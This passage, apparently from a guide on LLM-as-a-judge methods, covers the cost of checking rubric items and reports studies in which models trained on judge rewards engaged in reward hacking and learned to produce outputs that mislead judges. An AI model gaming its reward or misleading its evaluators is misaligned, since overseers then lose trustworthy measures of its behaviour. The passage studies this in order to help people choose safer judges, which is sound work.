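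If each criterion gets a separate call for each reply, comparing two replies on five criteria takes ten calls instead of one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that checking items in batches saves calls but loses accuracy, and that extra votes help less and less. A sensible compromise is to give mandatory items their own calls and batch the rest, provided that batching loses little accuracy on the test items.

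### When verdicts train a model

A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation, because the model learns whatever the judge rewards. Liu and colleagues studied this on general requests without checkable answers. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard and had it score about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on these scores to serve as judges, some giving only a score and others reasoning first. These judges supplied the reward for training three other models, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results.

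When models were trained with judges that gave only a score, their reward climbed toward the maximum, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually collapsed. Larger judges only delayed this reward hacking. Models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored well with gpt-oss-120b, partly because they learned to produce outputs that mislead judges.

Agreement with the standard did not predict these outcomes. All the figures below are for fine-tuned judges, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement:

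| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Result of training with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores by the standard |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Rubrics improved the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement but did not make it safe to use as a reward. Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. The successful judges had first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought and reasoned at length, with the 8-billion-parameter model averaging about 980 tokens. Versions that imitated shorter chains led to weaker results.

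These findings therefore don't justify using an off-the-shelf reasoning model as a reward. When Liu and colleagues trained models on rewards from Qwen3-4B, which they had not fine-tuned, the rewards rose quickly but the models improved only a little by the standard.

Someone choosing a judge for training should run a short training trial with each candidate and have people read samples of the model's output throughout. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also recommends testing how a judge affects the system it guides. In its experiments, finer rating scales often improved training without consistently making the judge more accurate. Using judges to pick the best of several replies or to guide a revision consistently improved the results. Either use may be safer to start with, since the model doesn't learn from the judge's mistakes.
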